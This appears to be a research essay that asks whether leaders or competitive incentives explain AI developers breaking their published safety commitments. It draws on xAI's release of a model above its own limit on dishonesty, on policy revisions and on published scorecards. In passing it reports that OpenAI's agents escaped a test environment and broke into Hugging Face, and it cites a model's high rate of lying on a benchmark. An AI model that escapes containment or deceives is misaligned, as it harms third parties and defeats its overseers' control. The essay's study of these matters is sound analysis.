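# Separating leadership effects from incentives in explaining AI developers' breaches of safety commitments

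## Two explanations of broken safety commitments

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their models for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what they will do when they find them. Some developers have kept to their frameworks better than others, and observers disagree about why. Many attribute the difference to the person in charge, while others attribute it to pressures that any leader would face, chiefly from competitors and investors. The disagreement is hard to settle because only five or six companies develop such systems, and most of them have had the same leader throughout.

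### xAI in August 2025

On 20 August 2025 xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, published a Risk Management Framework. Few developers promise numerical thresholds, but xAI (2025) did. Under one that was easy to check, it would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies when a prompt gives it a reason to. About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. Its dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an analysis by the watchdog group the Midas Project. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August.

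xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. The text of the framework gives that defence little help. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the rule and points out that it made no exception for any use or level of capability. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when the model acts on its own, as coding agents do. The press picked the case up a month later, when Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported the violation from company documents. The LessWrong post also calls xAI's thresholds nearly meaningless as a test of safety, so the episode is good evidence about whether xAI kept its word and poor evidence about how dangerous the model was.

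One reading is that Musk chose this. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes how, a month earlier, he had released the company's flagship model with no safety report, despite having called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The framework was also late. In a February draft, xAI (2025) had planned to release an updated version within three months, but it took six. On this reading, the August release looks like another decision by a man who does not feel bound by such documents.

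The other reading is that almost anyone in Musk's position would have done the same. xAI had started years after its main rivals. Coding was becoming the most important market, and demand for coding models would soon help Anthropic, one of those rivals, nearly triple its revenue in a few months. No law yet required xAI to follow its own framework. The company would have lost customers by holding the model back, and releasing it drew some criticism on a forum and in the trade press. Both readings predict what happened, so they are hard to tell apart here, as in all such cases.

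### Frameworks, breaches and revisions

The research organisation METR proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023 and keeps a survey of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more have since made the same promise. By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers that had published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve policies include capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new protections. Nine include conditions under which the company will stop a deployment, and eight include conditions under which it will stop development. All twelve allow the company to update the policy.

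That last provision requires a distinction between breaches and revisions. A breach is an act or omission that contradicts a commitment in force at the time. A revision changes the text of the commitment, whether to weaken or strengthen it, and is not itself a breach. xAI committed a breach with Grok Code Fast 1. Anthropic made a revision in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Many critics considered this more consequential than xAI's breach. OpenAI began a revision in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as a new model neared a critical threshold for cyberattack capability. (The "breach" in that title is a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another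 company.) Some developers reserve the right to revise in very broad terms. xAI (2026), in the framework it published that June, expects "significant changes" as its models improve.

Many cases are less clear than xAI's. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "High" in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text, but no independent body exists to settle the dispute.

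A similar dispute arose in September over another document, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which promises to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had then released three models without assigning any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. Any count of breaches depends on whether the person counting treats disputed cases like these as breaches.

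California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but leaves the content largely to them. Breaching a commitment can therefore now be illegal, but a company can still weaken a commitment it finds inconvenient.

### What a leadership effect is

A developer's leader is the person or small group with the final say on its releases and safety policy, usually the chief executive. Incentives are the pressures that funding, competitive position, product mix, corporate form and law put on whoever leads the firm. A leadership effect is how the firm's conduct would differ under another leader in the same situation.

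Some notation makes this exact. Write Y(leader, situation) for the firm's conduct. In the xAI case, let Y be 1 if the firm releases a model that exceeds its own limit and 0 if it holds the model back. Let A be Musk, and let s be xAI's situation in the last week of August 2025, with its investors, its rivals, its week-old framework and a finished coding model. Then Y(A, s) = 1, because the release happened. For some other leader B, the leadership effect is

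Y(A, s) − Y(B, s).

The effect is 1 if B would have held the model back, meaning that the release depended on Musk being leader, and 0 if B would have released it too. We can observe only one of the two terms, because xAI had one leader that week. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It arises in every question of the form "what would have happened if", and researchers address it by finding a substitute for the missing term.

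The size of the effect depends on who B is. Musk may have had no effect compared with an executive who had never thought about AI risk, but he may account for the entire difference if B is someone who treats a published limit as binding. "Any leader would have done it" is therefore a much stronger claim than it sounds, because it requires Y(B, s) = 1 for every plausible B. "This leader chose it" requires only one plausible B who would have acted otherwise, so it is a weak claim unless the person making it specifies who B is and how B might have come to hold the job.

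A leader's effect also depends on the firm's situation. A leader can hold a model back if the firm has a long lead and plenty of money, but may not be able to if it is about to run out of money. The same person could therefore matter a great deal in the first firm and hardly at all in the second. Both explanations can be true, so the useful question is how much each contributes in different firms.

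The behavior of another firm under another leader, such as Anthropic under Dario Amodei, is an imperfect stand-in for Y(B, s). Anthropic has its own investors, products and history, so the comparison changes the situation along with the leader. The leader and the situation may also differ for a common reason. A factor that influences both who leads a firm and how the firm behaves is a confounder, and its effect is easily mistaken for the leader's.

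For example, when a hospital gives its hardest operations to its best surgeon, her patients may die more often than her junior colleague's. The severity of the illness affects both who operates and how likely the patient is to die. Anyone who compares only their death rates will conclude that she is the worse surgeon.

Something similar could be true of Anthropic. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby describes it as a splinter group of people who thought OpenAI was not safe enough. Such a group would tend to choose a leader who shared its worry, and would press for strict rules whoever led it. Amodei might then get credit for the rules when much of it belonged to his colleagues.

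### Who blames what

The case against particular executives comes largely from people who have worked with them or compete with them. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board and voted in November 2023 to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported her complaint that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later wrote a 16,000-word investigation of Altman, which the law professor Kate Klonick analyzed for Lawfare, covering possible fraud and the company's safety problems, among other things. Such evidence can establish what a leader did, but it is a much weaker guide to what a successor would have done under the same investors.

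Founders also tend to favour the personal explanation, at least when explaining why their own company is different. In a memo to staff that leaked in March 2026, Amodei called OpenAI's public messaging about a Pentagon contract "safety theater" and an example of "who they really are". In *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, Goldman (2026) instead concluded from the memo that the safety of AI systems now depends on the incentives and rivalries of a few people. Amodei knows OpenAI from having worked there, but he is also its closest competitor and gains if customers believe him.

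Mallaby's history makes the founders' claim harder to accept. DeepMind's scientific founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at a lecture on safety. Musk and Altman planned OpenAI in 2015 as a more responsible DeepMind. Anthropic's founders then described their company in much the same way relative to OpenAI, and Musk had been saying for a decade that AI terrified him before he started xAI. If every founder professed concern about safety, that cannot explain why their firms behaved differently. Differences in how deeply the founders felt that concern still might, but they are much harder to measure.

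Holden Karnofsky's account supports the view that competition is to blame, and he is unusually well placed to judge because he helped design Anthropic's original policy. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while rivals kept building. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, arguing that investors and suppliers of computing power will not fund a firm whose safety commitments reduce returns. The prediction came before Anthropic revised its policy, which counts in its favour.

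Karnofsky's testimony has limits as evidence, because a company that has just weakened its rules has a strong reason to blame competition. He also says he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under the pressure. If he is right, the company had a strong incentive to misjudge a model but did not do so, and something else about the firm, perhaps its leader, prevented it.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, fits either explanation. It concerns a July attack in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company as defendants, and does not name Altman. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames an internal culture that puts growth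 ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has tested the allegation. Even if it is true, such a culture could come from the chief executive or from the market. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

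Toner no longer fits in either camp. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), a radio host asked her in September how seriously OpenAI had taken safety, and she answered that this was a question about the whole industry, whose companies were locked in a race. In November, on The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, Nilay Patel asked her whether Altman was trustworthy. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), she said that her position was clear and that she would "of course" vote to dismiss him again. But she added that we are in a bad way if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures, and more people with more perspectives involved in the decisions.

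Her argument doesn't require leaders to matter less than she once thought. If leaders had no effect on conduct, trusting one of them would be pointless. If they have a large effect, conduct depends heavily on who happens to hold the post, and on whether that person stays honest and stays in the job. Relying on a single person is unwise in both cases, so we cannot infer the size of the leadership effect from her argument.

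### What hangs on the answer

The choice of remedy depends on the size of the leadership effect. Replacing a chief executive improves a firm's conduct only if the successor the board and investors would actually choose would act differently in the same situation. If competition explains most breaches, a new leader will face the same choices and probably make them the same way.

Changing the corporate structure relies on someone with the power to overrule the leader being willing to use it. OpenAI has tried a version of this, under an October 2025 agreement with California that kept a nonprofit foundation in control of the for-profit company. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, found that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, and argued that it was never realistic to expect such a board to put the mission ahead of profit. More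 independent directors would be a sensible check on a reckless leader but a weaker one on competitive pressure, because they would face the same rivals and finances as the leader.

People who blame competition favour regulation because it changes the situation of every firm at once. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's policy failed because it bound only Anthropic. She wants an expert body to write the standards, as one does for company accounts in the United States. Dean Ball, whom she cites for the opposing view, thinks the technology is moving too fast for legislators to define the best standards, and he considers it a strength of SB 53 that it leaves them undefined. The law has hardly changed the incentives so far, because its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion. It also lets each company write the rules it must follow, which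 leaves much to the judgement of whoever runs the company.

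## What a breach record measures

To find out whether leaders or incentives explain broken commitments, we first need to measure how often each firm breaks them. A breach record lists a developer's known breaches, compiled by outsiders from public evidence. xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 would be one entry, and OpenAI's disputed releases might be others. Counting entries is a poor way to compare firms because the count mixes three quantities, only one of which is how well a firm keeps its commitments.

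### Three factors in one count

Let N be the number of commitments that came due in some period, b the share of them that the firm broke, and d the share of those breaches that outsiders detected. The number of recorded breaches is then

R = N × b × d.

Suppose Firm P made 40 promises and broke 4, Firm Q made 5 and broke 2, and outsiders found every breach. P looks worse because it has twice as many breaches on record, even though it broke 10% of its promises and Q broke 40%. If Q also publishes so little that outsiders find only one of its breaches, P will have four times as many on record and look worse still.

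| Firm | Promises due (N) | Share broken (b) | Share detected (d) | Recorded breaches (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 10% | 100% | 4 |
| Q | 5 | 40% | 100% | 2 |
| Q, publishing less | 5 | 40% | 50% | 1 |

Dividing recorded breaches by the number of promises gives R/N = b × d, which no longer depends on N but still depends on d, the share of breaches that outsiders catch. P's recorded rate would be 10% whether it broke 4 promises and outsiders caught them all or broke 16 and outsiders caught a quarter of them. In the second case, P would be no more reliable than Q.

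A leader can change all three factors, and the effects multiply. For two possible leaders A and B of the same firm in the same situation,

R(A) / R(B) = [N(A) / N(B)] × [b(A) / b(B)] × [d(A) / d(B)].

Suppose a firm would make twice as many promises under leader A as under leader B, break half as large a share of them, and publish enough for outsiders to catch twice as large a share of the breaches. Its record would show twice as many breaches under A (2 × ½ × 2 = 2), even though A is better at keeping promises. A risk-concerned leader, meaning one who said publicly beforehand that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, might well resemble A. Raw counts could therefore hide a real leadership effect or even reverse its sign.

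Leaders affect N when they decide whether to publish a framework and how precise to make it. xAI could exceed a 50% limit on dishonesty only because it had published one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published no framework and did not sign the Seoul pledge to write one, so it has no such commitments to breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that xAI's draft framework of February 2025 said the company would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, while the August version said that it "may" do so. A company can't break a promise that it may do something, so counting such sentences as commitments inflates N and makes the firm look more reliable than it is.

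The share broken, b, depends on the leader's release decisions and on whether the firm pays for the tests and safeguards it promised. Most people have this factor in mind when they ask whether a leader keeps commitments.

Whether a breach is detected depends largely on what the firm discloses and what it lets its staff say. Reporters established xAI's August breach from the company's own documents, and would have had much more trouble if it had published none. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic promised its staff an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its framework and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). All else equal, we should expect to hear about a larger share of Anthropic's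 breaches than of Meta's.

### Revisions made in time

A revision can remove a commitment just before it comes due. If Firm P withdraws four of its 40 promises a week before it would have broken them, its record shows 36 promises and no breaches. If it behaves the same way but withdraws the promises only after breaking them, its record shows four breaches.

In May 2025, a policy revision may have kept an Anthropic release from counting as a breach. Stelling and colleagues report that one week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company weakened its ASL-3 security standard, the protections it requires for its more dangerous models, with respect to attacks by insiders. Opus 4 required that standard, and outsiders don't know whether Anthropic would have failed the older version.

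xAI's case is a little different. Its February 2025 draft contained capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Since the February document was a draft, no commitment was in force in July and there was nothing to breach.

Neither case shows that a company revised its text to escape a promise. A company may learn that a threshold was badly chosen, even while preparing the release it applies to. But a record that leaves out revisions will favour the firms that revise earliest. A breach record should at least list each weakening next to the breaches, with the number of days until the company would have had to meet the old commitment.

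### Three published scorecards

Several groups have scored developers more systematically than a list of breaches can. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring whether firms keep promises. They studied eight commitments that fifteen companies made to the US government in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. These include testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

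The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average company satisfied 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI did best, with 83.3%, and Apple worst, with 13.3%.

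The seven companies that signed early, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. The gap was wider for membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, whose six members averaged 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. These findings largely overlap, because all six members were also early signers. Inflection, the only early signer outside the forum, scored 36.7%, below the later group's average. One company is weak evidence, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early matters by itself. The forum's members include the largest developers, so size and resources could explain both their membership and their scores.

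The scoring method also creates part of the link with the forum. One indicator gives companies credit for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and seven companies earned it largely through forum membership. But each indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points, and the gap between members and non-members is about 34 points. Even if membership also earned companies the credit for sharing information with one another, the two indicators would account for less than 7 points of the gap.

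Missing public evidence is a more serious obstacle to reading these scores as rates of promise-keeping. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an indicator whenever they found no adequate public evidence, although most of the commitments did not require the company to publish any. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but some of them may protect their weights well without saying so. A breach record has the opposite bias, because outsiders can detect few breaches by a company that publishes nothing. A secretive firm will therefore tend to look worse than an open one on this scorecard and better in a list of breaches, even if both behave the same way.

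Some companies got credit for promises they never had to act on. Fourteen of the 16 scored 100% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. Of the 16 companies, the eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%. The researchers also credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

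OpenAI's result depends heavily on the unit of counting. It missed five of the 30 indicators, or 17%. Those five belong to four of the eight commitments, so OpenAI fell short on half of them if keeping a commitment means satisfying every part. Both figures are correct, so anyone who compares firms by the number or share of promises broken has to choose a unit first and apply it to every firm.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, takes a broader approach. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence, and each gave letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, counting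 an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.88 and 0.87. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33) all failed.

These grades cover safety practice in general, and keeping commitments is a small part of that. xAI failed the current harms domain partly because users had generated sexual images of minors with its Grok model, which would be grave even if the company had never promised anything. A company can also get credit in the index for a promise it has not kept. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework and have not published one, yet the reviewers gave companies without frameworks some credit for signing safety commitments.

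However, the index captures revisions to commitments, which a breach record would omit. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework, a B-.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on their texts alone. They marked each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers divided the groups between them for the first scoring, and two others reviewed it.

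Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The Emirati company G42 came third at 24%, but SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, as the paper discloses. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could score much higher by copying each other's best provisions.

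This exercise is mainly about N in the formula. It measures how much a company has promised and how firmly, and the researchers acknowledge that they may overrate companies that write detailed commitments and then don't follow them.

### How far leaders' words enter the scores

Suppose companies whose leaders speak gravely about AI risk also score well on safety. If the scorers gave credit for grave speeches, the correlation would be circular and we would learn very little from it, because the safety scores would partly measure the speeches.

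This problem hardly affects Stelling and colleagues' scores, even though one of their criteria is a "strong tone from the top". They judged tone from the framework's language, without looking at speeches or interviews. The criterion makes up a third of the marks for risk culture, which makes up a tenth of governance, which makes up a quarter of the total, so it counts for about 0.8% of the overall score. Anthropic and xAI both got 50% on it, so it contributes nothing to the difference between them.

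The paper has a larger problem of the same kind because a framework is itself a company statement, and the company's leader normally has final say over it. A leader who warns of catastrophe in interviews will probably approve a framework that does the same. A correlation between a leader's speeches and these scores would show only that the company's statements are consistent with each other, not whether the company acts on them. xAI's framework scored 58% on risk culture, second only to Anthropic's 63%, yet xAI breached that framework with Grok Code Fast 1.

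The index openly counts what leaders say. One of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain is whether company leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and communicate them to outside audiences. Another is whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and the evidence sheet for that indicator notes who in the leadership signed. Z.ai's chief executive did, but nobody in the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. A third indicator, on policy engagement, draws on public statements and testimony.

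If the reviewers weighed all ten indicators equally, the first would make up 1.7% of a company's overall score and the three together 5%. But the reviewers could choose their own weights, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the true share or remove it. We can instead drop the whole information-sharing domain. Anthropic leads xAI by 2.01 points overall and would still lead by about 1.9 without that domain, using the published letter grades as approximate values. Direct credit for leaders' statements in that domain therefore can't explain much of the gap between these two companies.

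Indirect influence is harder to rule out. The reviewers knew which company they were grading, and some of them clearly had its leaders in mind. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor on the panel, called chief executives' recent gestures towards a coordinated slowdown "welcome", but complained that they were not telling people how urgent the risk was. A good impression of a leader could raise a company's grades in domains unrelated to speeches. However, the index also concludes that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' conduct, and a reviewer who notices such a mismatch may grade more harshly. We therefore don't know whether the leaders' words raise or lower the scores, or by how much.

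The index and the SaferAI paper also share material, so they don't independently confirm the same ranking. For its domain on safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected, though the institute's own reviewers did the grading. Both place Anthropic first and OpenAI second on frameworks, and some of that agreement comes from the shared indicators and evidence.

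Wang and colleagues' scores are the least affected by leaders' expressions of concern. None of their 30 indicators rewards such statements, and they did not count executives' testimony to Congress alone as sharing safety information with the government. But they relied entirely on what companies published about themselves. If leaders who worry about risk are also more open, their companies will score higher even without keeping more of their promises.

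### Commitments with a due event

A fair test needs an outcome that avoids these problems, and the best candidate is a list of commitments whose results outsiders can check. Each entry would give the commitment's exact wording, the date it took effect, the event that makes it come due, and the evidence that would show the company had complied. Whoever compiles the list should write down that evidence before looking at what the company did.

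xAI's limit on dishonesty meets the standard. It had a start date, it came due whenever xAI deployed a model, and a named benchmark showed whether the company had complied. By contrast, companies told the White House that they would commit "generally" to "advancing AI safety research". No event makes that promise come due, and almost any company can claim to have kept it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show completion. They also suggest that companies could publish a report six months after signing, to say what they have done about each one.

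Each due event would have one of four results: kept, broken, withdrawn or weakened shortly beforehand, or impossible to verify. The last two deserve their own categories because either can conceal a breach. Suppose a firm had ten commitments coming due, and it kept six, broke one, weakened one the week before, and left two that nobody could check. The share it broke, or would have broken under the original wording, is between 10% and 40%. That range is less satisfying than a single number, but it doesn't reward the firm for secrecy or timely revisions. If the ranges for two firms overlap, the evidence does not show which is more reliable.

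Firms have made fewer such commitments than one might hope, and often different ones. A promise to repeat safety evaluations at fixed intervals would be ideal, for example, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scores of 10% or less for evaluation frequency. Of the five leading developers they assessed, only Anthropic had made a firm promise of this kind. Comparing the five on that promise would penalise Anthropic for making it, because the others could not break it.

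Promises to publish safety information about new models are more useful. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI have made one in some form, though Google DeepMind's framework did not contain one when the researchers scored it. Such a promise can come due several times a year, and if the company publishes nothing, anyone can see that the document is missing. Nearly all breaches are then detected, so the recorded rate R/N is close to b, the quantity we want.

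Whether an omission counts as a breach also depends on its date. Stelling and colleagues cite the missing safety report for Grok 4 as a failure to follow through on xAI's framework. That framework was still a draft in July 2025, so the omission, however bad a practice, did not breach it, though the same omission six weeks later would have.

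## Why comparing six firms cannot separate leaders from incentives

Suppose outsiders had a fair breach record for every major developer, with the commitments and the required evidence settled in advance, and compared it with how much each firm's leaders worry about AI. They still could not tell whether the leaders' worry explained which firms kept their promises. Each firm also has its own corporate form, source of money and set of products, and six firms offer too few combinations to separate the effects of these from the effect of the leader.

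### The six firms in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The other four firms are ordinary listed companies or divisions of them.

| Firm | Leader and stated view of AI risk | Corporate form and control | Main funding | Competitive position | Product mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei; warns of catastrophe, wants mandatory safety tests | Listed benefit corporation; a trust elects most directors, founders cast 50.1% of other votes | Outside investors and a November 2026 stock listing | Among the top three | AI models, mostly for businesses |
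| OpenAI | Sam Altman; warns of catastrophe, wants government to be able to slow development | Private benefit corporation; a nonprofit foundation appoints the board | Outside investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank | Among the top three | AI models for businesses and the public |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis; warns of catastrophe, wants a standards body to test models | Division of Alphabet, whose founders hold most of the votes | Alphabet's profits from advertising and cloud services | Among the top three | AI models, search, cloud services |
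| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg; mainly fears control of AI by a few | Listed company; Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Advertising profits and borrowing | Behind the top three | Social networks, AI models |
| xAI | Elon Musk; has warned of catastrophe for a decade | Division of SpaceX; Musk holds 85% of the votes | SpaceX's share sales, loans and computing contracts | Behind the top three | The Grok chatbot, the social network X, computing capacity |
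| Microsoft | Satya Nadella; not known for warnings of catastrophe | Listed company with no controlling shareholder | Profits from software and cloud services | Behind with its own models, but a large seller of OpenAI's | Software, cloud services |

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, which covers July 2026, describes their more recent proposals. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. Amodei called for mandatory testing, and Altman wanted government, not any one company, to decide whether to slow down. Zuckerberg saw broad access to AI as a safeguard against its control by a handful of companies and governments. The table's evidence is weakest for Nadella. Microsoft signed an open letter that month in support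 of freely downloadable models, but Google, Meta and OpenAI did too, so the signature is weak evidence of his view of catastrophe.

Voting control varies differently from corporate form. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), trustees with no financial stake elect most of its directors, and a company owned by its seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The founders own only about 10% of the stock, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the design borrows from Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies. Altman has no comparable protection. According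 to OpenAI's *Our structure*, only the foundation holds the special voting rights, and it can replace the company's directors at any time.

The competitive column shows each firm's position at only one point in time. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI between July and September. By late October, Google had announced a model that topped a widely used index of benchmark scores, although Mowshowitz complained that customers could not yet use it. The competitive pressure on a release decision may therefore have been quite different in August than in November.

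### Columns that move together

The six firms' funding sources closely track their product mix. Google, Meta and Microsoft had large, profitable businesses before they built frontier models, and they pay for AI out of those profits. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI and depend on investors. xAI was in the same position until SpaceX bought it in February 2026, but SpaceX's satellite business does not earn enough to fund xAI alone. The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control* put the satellite division's operating profit at $1.19 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and the AI division's loss at $2.47 billion.

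Leaders' views and competitive position also line up, with one exception. The top three firms all have leaders who warn of catastrophe and ask for outside oversight, while only xAI among the other three has a leader known for such warnings. The Future of Life Institute also gives the top three its highest overall grades. This may be because worried leaders run safer firms, but firms in front may also find it easier to spend time on safety, because a month's delay hurts them less than it would hurt a firm trying to catch up.

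Comparing two firms that differed only in leadership would help a great deal, but no such pair exists. Anthropic and OpenAI are similar in several columns. Both are benefit corporations near the front of the field, and The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026) reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, now gets most of its revenue from businesses. But one firm is publicly traded and the other is not, their boards answer to different bodies, and OpenAI has a much larger consumer product. Their leaders' stated views also barely differ, so comparing the two firms cannot show whether those views matter.

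Meta and xAI make a better contrast on that point. Both own a social network, have models that trail the leading ones, and have a founder with a majority of the votes, but Musk has warned of catastrophe far more than Zuckerberg has. xAI has the lower safety grade and broke its own limit on dishonesty, the opposite of what we would expect if a leader's public concern mattered most. However, Meta pays for its AI out of a very profitable advertising business, while xAI's losses exceed its revenue, so money could explain the gap as easily as differences between the two men.

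### The arithmetic of chance

Imagine that three of the six leaders are risk-concerned and three are not, that three firms have good breach records and three have bad ones, and that the two divisions match perfectly. To judge how surprising this is, we can ask how often it would happen if leaders' views had nothing to do with records. In that case, any three of the six firms would be equally likely to have the good records. The number of ways to choose three firms from six is

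(6 × 5 × 4) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 20.

Only one of those 20 choices consists of the three firms with risk-concerned leaders, so a perfect match would occur by chance with probability 1/20, or 5%. This is a one-sided probability because it counts only a match in the expected direction. The opposite match, in which every risk-concerned leader has a bad record, would be just as striking, and it is realistic because such leaders may make more promises and disclose more breaches. Counting both directions gives a two-sided probability of 2/20, or 10%.

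Researchers conventionally take a result seriously only if the probability of getting one at least as strong by chance is 5% or less. With six firms, a perfect match barely meets that threshold if the researcher predicted its direction beforehand. It misses the threshold without that prediction, and an imperfect match misses it either way.

A three-three split is the most favourable case, but the leaders in the table split four to two. Musk's long record of warnings puts him in the risk-concerned group with Amodei, Altman and Hassabis. There are 15 ways to split six leaders four to two, so a perfect match would have a one-sided probability of 1/15, or about 7%. Moving Musk to the other group because xAI behaved badly would be circular, because we would be using his firm's record to classify his views.

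The published grades are even less promising. The Future of Life Institute did not grade Microsoft, so Zuckerberg is the only one of the five remaining leaders who is not risk-concerned. The grades would match the leaders' concern about risk perfectly only if Meta came last, which would happen by chance one time in five. Meta came fourth, ahead of xAI.

People who compare these firms usually consider many traits besides the leader's view of risk. They might ask whether the founder still runs the firm, whether it sells mainly to businesses, whether it is publicly traded, and so on. Suppose someone tries ten independent traits, each of which splits the firms three and three. Each trait has a 90% chance of not matching the records in either direction, so the chance that at least one of them matches perfectly is

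1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

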